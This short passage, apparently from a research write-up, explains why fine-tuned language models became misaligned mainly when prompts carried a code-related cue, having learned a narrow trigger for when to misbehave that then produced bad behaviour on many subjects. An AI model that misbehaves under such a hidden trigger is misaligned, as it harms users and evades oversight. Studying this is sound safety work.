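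The principle fits the results better when the training data also include harmless chats. Those chats count against being malicious everywhere but not against being malicious only around code, and the models became misaligned mainly when the prompt contained a cue from the code. The cue still brought out bad behaviour on many subjects, so the models had learned a narrow rule about when to misbehave but not about what kind of misbehaviour to show.
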